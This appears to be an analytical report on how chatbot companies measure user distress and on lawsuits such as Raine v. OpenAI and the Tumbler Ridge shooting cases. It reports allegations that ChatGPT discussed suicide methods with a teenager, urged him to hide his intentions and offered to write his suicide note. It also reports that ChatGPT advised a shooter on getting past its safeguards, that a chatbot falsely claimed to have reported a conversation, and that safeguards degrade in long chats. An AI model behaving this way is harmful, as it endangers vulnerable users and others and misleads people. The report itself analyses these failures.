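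xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 included a test of sycophancy, which describes the model and not its users. Google, Meta and Character.AI had likewise published no weekly share of users in distress by October 2025. Character.AI's figures would be particularly interesting, because people come to its companion chatbots for a relationship, and its rate of attachment is likely to be much higher than ChatGPT's. That autumn the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Publishing its rates of distress before and after would have shown other companies whether such a ban helps.

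As with Meta's research, a company that measures harm takes a risk that competitors avoid by staying silent. OpenAI's figures led to headlines about a million suicidal users, while a rival with twice the rate could have published nothing and attracted no attention. Requiring every large company to use common definitions would reduce that risk, because no company would stand out just for measuring harm.

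### Regular figures that outsiders can check

Platformer welcomed the October figures and hoped for an update within six months or a year. An opinion piece in Psychiatric Times (2025) called OpenAI "unconscionable" for neglecting systematic surveillance of harms and transparent reporting. That criticism is unfair if applied to October 2025, when OpenAI had just published more than its competitors, although one set of figures does not amount to systematic surveillance.

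Researchers began to organise around the problem in October 2026, when the AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference at the University of North Carolina. One speaker, Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, called the situation "a public health emergency" and said that not even the companies understand the psychological damage their products can cause. Prevalence figures alone can't establish an emergency, but her point about the companies is a good argument for giving outsiders better data.

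OpenAI already publishes other statistics on a schedule. Its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks down a quarter's growth by age, country and users' probable gender. OpenAI could produce a table of distress signs for the same quarter with little extra work. Some laws now require reports on suicidal users.

OpenAI warned that improvements to its methods might make later figures impossible to compare with earlier ones. To show the effect of a change, it could run its old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations, just as statisticians calculate both the old and the new price index for one period when they change the basket of goods. If the old classifier flagged 0.15 per cent of the conversations and the new one 0.20 per cent, readers would know that a rise of that size comes from the method.

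Besides the final table, an independent checker would need the definitions, OpenAI's sampling method, and enough conversations, with names removed, for its own clinicians to estimate the error rates. The checker could keep this material confidential and still publish a corrected share with a margin of error.

### The privacy objection

To find people in distress, software has to search conversations that users believed were private. Techdirt, a technology blog, argues that lawsuits against chatbot companies push them towards "more surveillance, more snitching, and less privacy for everyone". People who can't afford a therapist, or who fear what one might write down, may value ChatGPT because they think nobody else will read what they tell it. If they come to expect monitoring, some will stop confiding in it. They may lose a source of comfort, and the measured rate of distress would fall even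 though they felt no better.

Many users have less privacy than they suppose. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. A company that lets people read conversations to improve its product can't easily cite privacy as a reason for refusing to count cases of distress.

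The objection is weak against prevalence figures, because a company doesn't need to search everyone's conversations to produce them. To estimate a share of 0.15 per cent to within 0.01 percentage points, it needs a random sample of about 575,000 users, or fewer than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT also has to process every message to answer it, so privacy depends on what the company keeps and who can see it. The company can have a program add up the flags and store only the total. Anthropic used a similar approach in its 2025 study, with software that summarised and grouped conversations so that analysts saw the groups and not the individual chats.

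A company can also publish a total with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds a random number to the count, typically about 10 in either direction, so that nobody can work out from the result whether a particular person is in it. An error of 10 makes no practical difference to a count of 1.2 million.

None of this works for Trusted Contact or parental alerts, because both require the company to know whom to help. The objection is much stronger here, and consent is the best answer to it. An adult who signs up for Trusted Contact has agreed to the search and chosen who will be told. A teenager whose parent receives the alerts may have had much less choice, and an alert could leave a teenager with an abusive parent worse off.

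OpenAI has also said that it plans to encrypt messages on users' devices so that even the company can't read them. Fully automated systems would detect danger and pass only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. That would answer much of Techdirt's complaint, but the encryption conflicts with the human review. Some program must be able to unlock a dangerous conversation for reviewers to see it, and users would have to trust OpenAI's account of when that happens. Outside researchers could no longer check the classifier's errors by reading a random sample of chats unless the users had agreed to share them.

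## Raine v. OpenAI: flagged messages from one user

The best-known lawsuit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

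### From homework to 377 flags

According to the parents' *Complaint* (2025), Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he wrote to it about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he told it that when his anxiety was bad, he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

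The parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him from January and continued to do so after he uploaded photographs of injuries in March. They also allege that it urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. Their *First Amended Complaint* lists what OpenAI's moderation software allegedly recorded.

| What the parents allege | Figure |
|---|---|
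| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged messages scored above 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Average daily use, March 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| Self-harm score of the last photograph he uploaded | 0% |

ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". The parents say OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him, although the company could have stopped the chats or sent them to a human reviewer.

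The parents present the scores as a record made at the time, but they don't explain how their lawyers had them on the day they sued, before OpenAI had to hand over any records. OpenAI offers moderation software to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case the scores would show what OpenAI could have found, which is weaker evidence than scores it already had on file. OpenAI's logs could show whether it scored the messages at the time.

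Two other figures in the complaint are weaker evidence than they seem. The parents cite OpenAI's claim that the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. But OpenAI later estimated that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, so a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.95 per cent of messages correctly. The parents also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Some of these mentions were probably referrals to a helpline with "suicide" in its name, but most probably were not.

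### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company made four main points.

- **Earlier risk.** Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says he was taking a medication that could make such thoughts worse, according to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.
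- **Referrals to help.** ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports.
- **Breach of the terms of use.** The terms require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI attributes any harm partly to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes.
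- **Legal defences.** Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists comparative fault, meaning that others share the blame, and Section 230. Companies often list every possible defence at this stage, so OpenAI may never press the second.

OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT allegedly gave him "a pep talk" and offered to write his suicide note.

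The point about earlier risk is well founded, since even the parents quote a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But a defendant can be liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse, so his history does not rule out liability. It also makes the danger easier to foresee, because he described that history to ChatGPT. Any further warning signs OpenAI finds in the transcripts would strengthen its argument about causation but weaken its argument that it could not have known.

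If each referral was a response to a flagged message, about a quarter of the flagged messages got one, which is evidence that the safeguards often worked. But the referrals also mean that OpenAI's software treated the same teenager as at risk more than 100 times, while the flags became more frequent. After the first dozen referrals, a careful company would have had reason to doubt that another would help.

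OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is its weakest. The company had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who wanted to hurt themselves, so it foresaw that such people would use ChatGPT. The rule requiring parental consent may even help the family, unless OpenAI can show that it did something to check for consent.

### The rules on self-harm conversations

The amended complaint contains the same seven legal claims as the original but puts much more weight on the accusation that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. If a jury believed that accusation, the parents would be more likely to get punitive damages.

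| Date | What the rules said about self-harm | The parents' reading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources; don't "change or quit the conversation" | ChatGPT had to keep suicidal users talking |
| February 2025 | "Take extra care"; try to prevent imminent harm; never encourage or enable self-harm | Self-harm was no longer on the list of prohibited content |

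The parents read the 2022 rule too broadly. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not asking for content that promotes suicide, and a flat "I can't answer that" would be a poor reply. The parents cite a letter from clinicians who recommended a much better one, in which ChatGPT immediately states that it is not human and directs the user to a trusted person or a helpline. The 2022 rule didn't require that reply.

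The 2024 instruction not to quit the conversation was sensible for a user who wanted to talk about despair but dangerous for one who kept asking about methods, and a good rule would have treated the two cases differently. OpenAI's rules still prohibited helping with self-harm, so if the allegations are true, ChatGPT broke those rules repeatedly. The parents' stronger argument is therefore that OpenAI had no working check to detect when ChatGPT broke its rules.

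They also point out that Adam's use rose after February 2025, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. The timing fits their theory, but his use could also have risen because his condition was getting worse for other reasons. OpenAI could test the theory by comparing other users' conversations from before and after the change.

The parents also allege, "on information and belief", that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase when they don't yet have direct evidence. The allegation conflicts with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for distress. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if software was scoring messages but nobody was studying the scores.

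### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

Long use would be riskier even if the safeguards did not degrade. Suppose that ChatGPT has a 1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer to any one flagged message, and that each answer is independent. Over 377 flagged messages, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.99^377), although a company that tests one message at a time would rate the model 99 per cent safe.

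The parents argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in roughly this way. They cite a later technical report in which the model scored 100 per cent on single questions about self-harm instructions and 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The second test may also have had harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is large for a product that people use mainly in conversation.

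OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" but gave no date. The date matters for the failure-to-warn claim. If staff knew before April 2025, the company was selling a product with a fault they knew about, which mostly affected its heaviest users, and it could have warned those users and their parents in one sentence. If staff found out later, the Raines have to argue that proper testing would have revealed the fault sooner. The Raines accuse OpenAI of hiding the fault until they sued. OpenAI says it had planned to write about the subject after its next major update, but did so early because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

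### Whether the flags amount to knowledge

In describing the flags, the parents don't allege that any employee read them. Under the usual rule, a company knows what its people know, so the flags alone don't prove that OpenAI had actual knowledge of Adam's danger. Tech Observer describes a clearer case, in which Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications he sent it in 2025. If an employee opened one, OpenAI's position would resemble that of Nora's chatbot company after her sister's email.

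The case for constructive knowledge is much stronger, because so many flags came from one account. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, which is uncertain, the expected number of Adam's 181 higher-scoring messages that concerned self-harm is at least about 100 (23 × 0.9 plus 158 × 0.5). A novelist could send a similar number, but a reviewer who opened the account would have found a 16-year-old describing his own life and could have ruled out fiction within minutes.

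Counting flags by account would also have made human review affordable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 0.15 per cent of them showed explicit signs of suicidal intent, as OpenAI later estimated, that was 750,000 people. If one in 50 of those people had 20 or more flagged messages in a week, as Adam allegedly did, reviewers would have had 15,000 accounts to read. At ten minutes each, that is a week's work for about 63 full-time staff. The one in 50 is a guess, but a company of OpenAI's size could have paid for the review even if the true share were five times higher.

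The score of 0 per cent for the last photograph helps both sides. OpenAI can argue that its software gave no warning at the most dangerous moment. The parents can answer that months of earlier flags should have counted, and that ChatGPT's reply included the words "I know what you're asking". Like a flag, a chatbot's reply is not an employee's belief, but this one suggests that software could detect the danger from the conversation, even though the image classifier missed it.

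The law may still not require a company to act on what it should have known about one user. American courts rarely require people to rescue strangers. But that principle protects OpenAI less if ChatGPT made the danger worse, because people generally must take reasonable care not to injure others. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, and the flags matter mainly as evidence that OpenAI could have detected the danger.

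### Stopping the chat, calling a reviewer or telling a parent

Refusing to discuss suicide methods requires the least certainty that a user is at risk, because a novelist who is refused loses little. Ending the conversation is harder to justify. Adam might have turned to his family, to whom he felt close, or he might have been left alone at night with nobody to talk to. A reasonable compromise would have been for ChatGPT to stop discussing the subject with a 16-year-old, display a short message like the one the clinicians proposed, and send the account to a reviewer.

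OpenAI said in August 2025 that it already sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm other people to a small trained team, which could ban accounts and contact the police. It gave users' privacy as its reason for not calling the police about self-harm, but privacy doesn't explain why a similar team could not read Adam's chats and write to him. OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature, introduced in 2026, shows that such review is feasible.

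A parent was probably the person best placed to help, but OpenAI had no reliable way to reach one. It introduced parental controls only after the boy's death. Its terms of use already required parental consent, so it could have asked for a parent's email address when a teenager signed up. Some teenagers would have lied about their age, and a few would have been less safe if an abusive parent had received an alert. A reviewer could have weighed those risks for this boy, who had told the chatbot he was 16 and whose messages were being flagged more often each week.

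### Blocking song lyrics and blocking self-harm

The parents point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and lyrics. They conclude that OpenAI had the technology to stop conversations about suicide and chose not to use it.

Their own examples show less than that, because in both ChatGPT refused a request without ending the conversation. When someone asks for the full text of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, ChatGPT declines because the book is under copyright. When Adam asked for a picture of a public figure, it declined and offered to help with something else. Copyright is also an easier problem, because a request for a named book is usually unambiguous and a mistaken refusal hurts nobody. A remark about wanting to disappear could be despair, a joke or a line from a song, and a cold reply could do harm.

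The comparison works much better for instructions, because a request for a method of suicide is about as easy to recognise as a request for lyrics, and refusing it is nearly always right. OpenAI agrees that ChatGPT should refuse, and says its classifiers automatically block answers that break its safety training. So the parents overstate their case when they say the company chose not to use such tools for self-harm. The comparison does support the claim that OpenAI's block on dangerous instructions should have been at least as dependable as its block on lyrics. OpenAI's test results for the two blocks would be good evidence of whether it was, if the court orders the company to produce them.

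### What *Garcia* settled

Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies was the first in the country over a death linked to an AI company's product, according to her lawyers. She filed it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling partly because the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, so the company could argue the point again with more evidence.

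Character.AI agreed to settle *Garcia* in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. A federal trial judge's ruling in Florida doesn't bind a state court in California, though the Raines can cite it as a persuasive example. It helps them most on features such as memory, which they can describe without relying on any particular sentence ChatGPT wrote. It helps less with their most shocking evidence, which consists entirely of such sentences. *Garcia* also gives little guidance on flagged messages, because the judge was deciding whether the claims could proceed, not what the company's software had detected.

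### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, four of them over deaths. They asked the courts to manage their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request and coordinated 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose chatbot falsely told him it had reported their conversation, brought one of the 12 cases.

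The order paused every case until a permanent judge took over, and barred new court disputes over evidence or the wording of complaints. It set no trial date. Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

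The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service.

Coordinating the cases probably delayed the Raines' lawsuit, but it should make internal documents easier to get, since lawyers can request them once and use them in every case. The most useful documents for the Raines would be the original logs of Adam's flagged messages, any count of flagged messages per account, and the first message in which an employee described safeguards failing in long chats.

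OpenAI may find it harder to deny that it knew of the risk in a newer case than in the Raines' case. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts since late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, acknowledged ChatGPT's weakness in long conversations and estimated that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal intent. The company can still contest what caused his death, but it can hardly argue that it did not foresee users like him.

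## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account and no call to police

OpenAI employees reviewed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company closed it in June 2025 because of what she had written about violence, but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI can't easily deny that it knew what she had written in that account, so the lawsuits that followed are largely about what it should have done with that knowledge. Adam Raine's parents, by contrast, do not allege that anyone at OpenAI read his flagged messages.

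### The decision of June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence two weeks after the shooting. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the rules. It also considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to AP (2026). But its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning.

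Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after her name became public. By then she had killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. The B.C. government (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

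People disagree about what happened inside OpenAI in June. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a February report in the *Wall Street Journal* that staff had argued over the case. Seven victims' families sued in April, and thirty more people who were at the school sued on 2 September. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes the newer allegations and OpenAI's response.

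| | OpenAI | The *Journal*'s report | The lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wrote | Content that broke its rules on violence | Gun-violence scenarios, over several days | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| What staff thought | They found no credible and imminent planning | About a dozen discussed it, and some urged a call to police | Investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended a call |
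| Who decided | Not the public relations side | Management | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane, with Sam Altman's approval |
| Why | The case did not meet the threshold | The case did not meet the threshold, according to a spokeswoman | To protect the company's image |

The allegation about Lehane is weak so far, because the plaintiffs make it "on information and belief" and so probably have no direct evidence yet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. The families who sued in April alleged a related motive, that a report to the police would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026).

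Kwon's denial, as quoted, does not settle whether the investigators recommended calling the police. That matters more than who overruled them, because if they did recommend it, trained staff had told the company that the threat was credible. A public relations motive for not calling would mainly affect punitive damages.

### Why the threat did not count as imminent

OpenAI would call the police only if a case was both credible and imminent. The attack came eight months later, so the people who applied the rule were right that it was not imminent, but the rule itself is harder to defend. Imminence is a sensible condition for sending armed officers to a house that night, but a poor one for passing on information, because police who hear of a possible attack months ahead have time to talk to the family and find out whether there are guns in the home.

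OpenAI also had to judge credibility from the chats alone. AP reports that Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder. Apparently nobody had the chats, the game and the police history together. A call from OpenAI would have let the police compare her chats with what they already knew. This is probably the best ethical argument for referring such a case even when the company is unsure.

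### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect strangers

People generally have no legal duty to control others or warn about them. The main exceptions require a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. OpenAI had no relationship with the students of Tumbler Ridge, so the plaintiffs need to show that it had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar or find another basis for a duty.

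The best-known exception concerns therapists. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained the student briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

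California has since narrowed the duty by statute. Therapists are liable only if a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and they can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. The statute does not require the threat to be imminent, so OpenAI's threshold was harder to meet on that point.

The requirement of an identifiable victim is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had threatened no particular child. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since loosened its criteria because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She may have been describing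 Van Rootselaar's chats. If they mentioned no particular school or person, *Thompson* would help OpenAI, although warning every parent in a neighbourhood is much harder than making one call to the police.

A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. People tell ChatGPT things they tell nobody else, often for months, and OpenAI can read what they write, end their access and call the police. But a therapist agrees to treat each patient, is trained to judge danger and has perhaps a few dozen patients. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and no employee ever becomes aware of most of them. A court would probably not decide that OpenAI has a therapist's duties to all of them.

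A narrower duty seems more reasonable. It would begin only once a trained employee had read a user's conversations and concluded that the user was seriously dangerous. It would cover very few accounts and apply only to companies with actual knowledge of the danger. But it would also give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, unless the law required them to have some.

### Doing a safety task carelessly

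Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which California courts follow, covers people who take on a task that they should recognise as necessary to protect others. They are liable for harm from doing it carelessly if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Their carelessness increased the danger.
- They had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims.
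- The harm happened because someone relied on them.

OpenAI had taken on the job of finding violent users, reviewing them and deciding whom to report, and British Columbia's lawsuit seems to draw on this. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) quotes the province's claim that OpenAI "stayed silent and assumed the risk" of whatever followed.

None of the three conditions clearly fits. Reliance is doubtful, because OpenAI first described its police referrals prominently in August 2025, and there is no sign that anyone in Tumbler Ridge took fewer precautions because of them. The police and the school did not hand over their duties to OpenAI. To show that OpenAI increased the danger, the plaintiffs would have to prove that Tumbler Ridge was less safe than if the company had never reviewed the account. Banning her account without calling the police might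 have had that effect if it led her to use a new account that no reviewer was watching, but that is speculation.

The second account may still be the plaintiffs' better example of carelessness, because noticing that a banned user has returned is more routine than the hard judgment of whether a teenager's violent stories are a real threat. OpenAI's failure to notice looks careless if she signed up again with the same phone number or on the same device, but much less so if she used new details.

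If ChatGPT itself made the danger worse, the ordinary duty of care would apply, and the plaintiffs would not need a special relationship. *Mother Jones* magazine has reported that ChatGPT praised a gun accessory the shooter had made and advised her on getting past its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If that is accurate, the plaintiffs could say that they are suing over what OpenAI's product did as well as the company's failure to call the police. They have also claimed that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, which is much harder to prove because it normally requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it.

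### The defence in the Florida State University case

OpenAI has already argued in the lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into the company over the attack, according to Bond.

The argument that OpenAI could not have known is much weaker for Tumbler Ridge, because it had reviewed the attacker's first account closely enough to consider calling the police. The Florida shooting had also happened two months before that review. If OpenAI had learned by then that the Florida suspect used ChatGPT, its reviewers had a recent reason to take violent chats seriously. OpenAI can still say that many people write about gun violence and hurt nobody, so knowing that she wrote about it is different from knowing that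 she would attack a school. It can also say that it did not know about her second account.

If a court decides that a chatbot company never has to warn third parties about a user, how much the company knew makes no difference to a claim that it failed to warn them. OpenAI's own policy does not settle whether the law required a warning, because companies often promise more than the law requires. Fortune reported that Altman wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but someone can regret not doing something that the law did not require.

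### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own review team's recommendation to contact the RCMP. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may well be true, but a civil plaintiff has to show that a call would more likely than not have prevented it.

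In *Tarasoff* the psychologist called the police, and the killing happened anyway. A call about Van Rootselaar might have worked better, because the RCMP would have had months to act and Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize a person's guns on safety grounds. But officers already knew of her mental health problems. OpenAI can argue that one more report would have changed nothing, and the province can answer that the report would have given police something they lacked, a description of gun violence. The RCMP's files on its earlier contacts with her would be the best evidence of who is right.

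Damages are another problem for the province. It says any proceeds would support the community and help build a new school. But according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station, the federal and provincial governments are already paying $200 million for a school and a health centre. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary. Lee, a British Columbia lawyer, calls the province's legal theory new and its obstacles real in a July commentary, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*.

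OpenAI wants the cases to move to British Columbia. In September it asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the shooting involves local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that many of the witnesses and records are in the province. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account. The location also affects how much the plaintiffs could recover. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978, and the cap is now roughly half a million Canadian dollars, while California has no such cap for cases of this kind.

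Canadian law would not clearly favour OpenAI on the threshold. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man facing trial in British Columbia told a psychiatrist of his plan to kill prostitutes in one area of Vancouver. Canada's Supreme Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this, although privilege normally protects what an accused person tells an expert hired by the defence. The court looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, and said a danger could be imminent without a particular date. The decision permits disclosure but does not require it. Still, it suggests that a threat to a group can be specific enough and that a danger eight months away can still be imminent.

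### The cost of a lower threshold

A company that refers more users to the police will find more of the dangerous ones, but it will also refer many people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, OpenAI's reviewers read 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 200 | 2,000 |
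| Future attackers among them | 4 | 7 |
| Referrals for each future attacker | 50 | About 286 |

The looser threshold adds 1,800 referrals, which include three more attackers, or one for every 600. If the police stop one attack in three, the extra referrals prevent one attack.

Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what the police do. Preventing one school shooting would justify 1,800 conversations with trained officers, but not 1,800 visits by armed officers who expect a killer, because some of the people they visit will be in crisis. About a fifth of the people whom American police shoot and kill have shown signs of mental illness, according to the *Washington Post*'s count. Anyone with a few minutes at an enemy's unlocked laptop could also abuse the looser threshold by typing threats into a chatbot so that the police visit the owner.

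Some users would also stop confiding in the chatbot. If three of the ten future attackers stop writing about violence because they fear a report, the looser threshold catches about five attackers instead of seven and loses most of its advantage. People who only wanted to talk about violent thoughts would lose an outlet that may have helped them. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made the same objection about patients. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that American state laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it gives the objection some support. The objection may apply less to chatbots, because users already know that a technology company stores what they type.

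OpenAI could have stopped requiring that a threat be imminent and still required that it be credible. When trained reviewers thought a threat of serious violence was credible, OpenAI would then refer the user to a police unit that specialises in assessing threats, even if the reviewers saw no date or target. This would add far fewer referrals than reporting every violent account. If the *Journal*'s sources are right that several employees urged OpenAI to call the police, Van Rootselaar's case would probably have qualified, and OpenAI should have called whether or not the law required it.

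### OpenAI's new rules and Canada's response

OpenAI has since moved in roughly this direction. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. She also wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under the new criteria. The company promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems, and direct distressed users to local help.

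O'Leary did not give the date of the new criteria, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for it (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The date could matter a great deal in court. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had consulted experts about the criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened them before the shooting. In that case, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence against the new criteria. It still had its record of the June decision, and a careful company would probably have looked again at the cases that had divided its staff. The rule of evidence that protects later safety improvements would not cover a change made before the shooting.

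Canada's federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, two days before the letter. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said he was disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its protocols, as Osman reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (2026). Two earlier attempts to pass an online harms law had failed, according to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), two McGill University researchers urged ministers to include chatbots in a new version of the law. The government reconvened its expert panel on online harms, according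 to The Logic. British Columbia's ministers also pressed Ottawa for legislation.

### The order to release the chats

OpenAI gave information about Van Rootselaar to the RCMP after the shooting, but Sharma says OpenAI refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history. The company also asked the court in San Francisco to keep the chats sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them as a whole and ordered their release on 8 December, The Canadian Press reports.

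OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. The judge found that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Much of the material had already appeared in the press.

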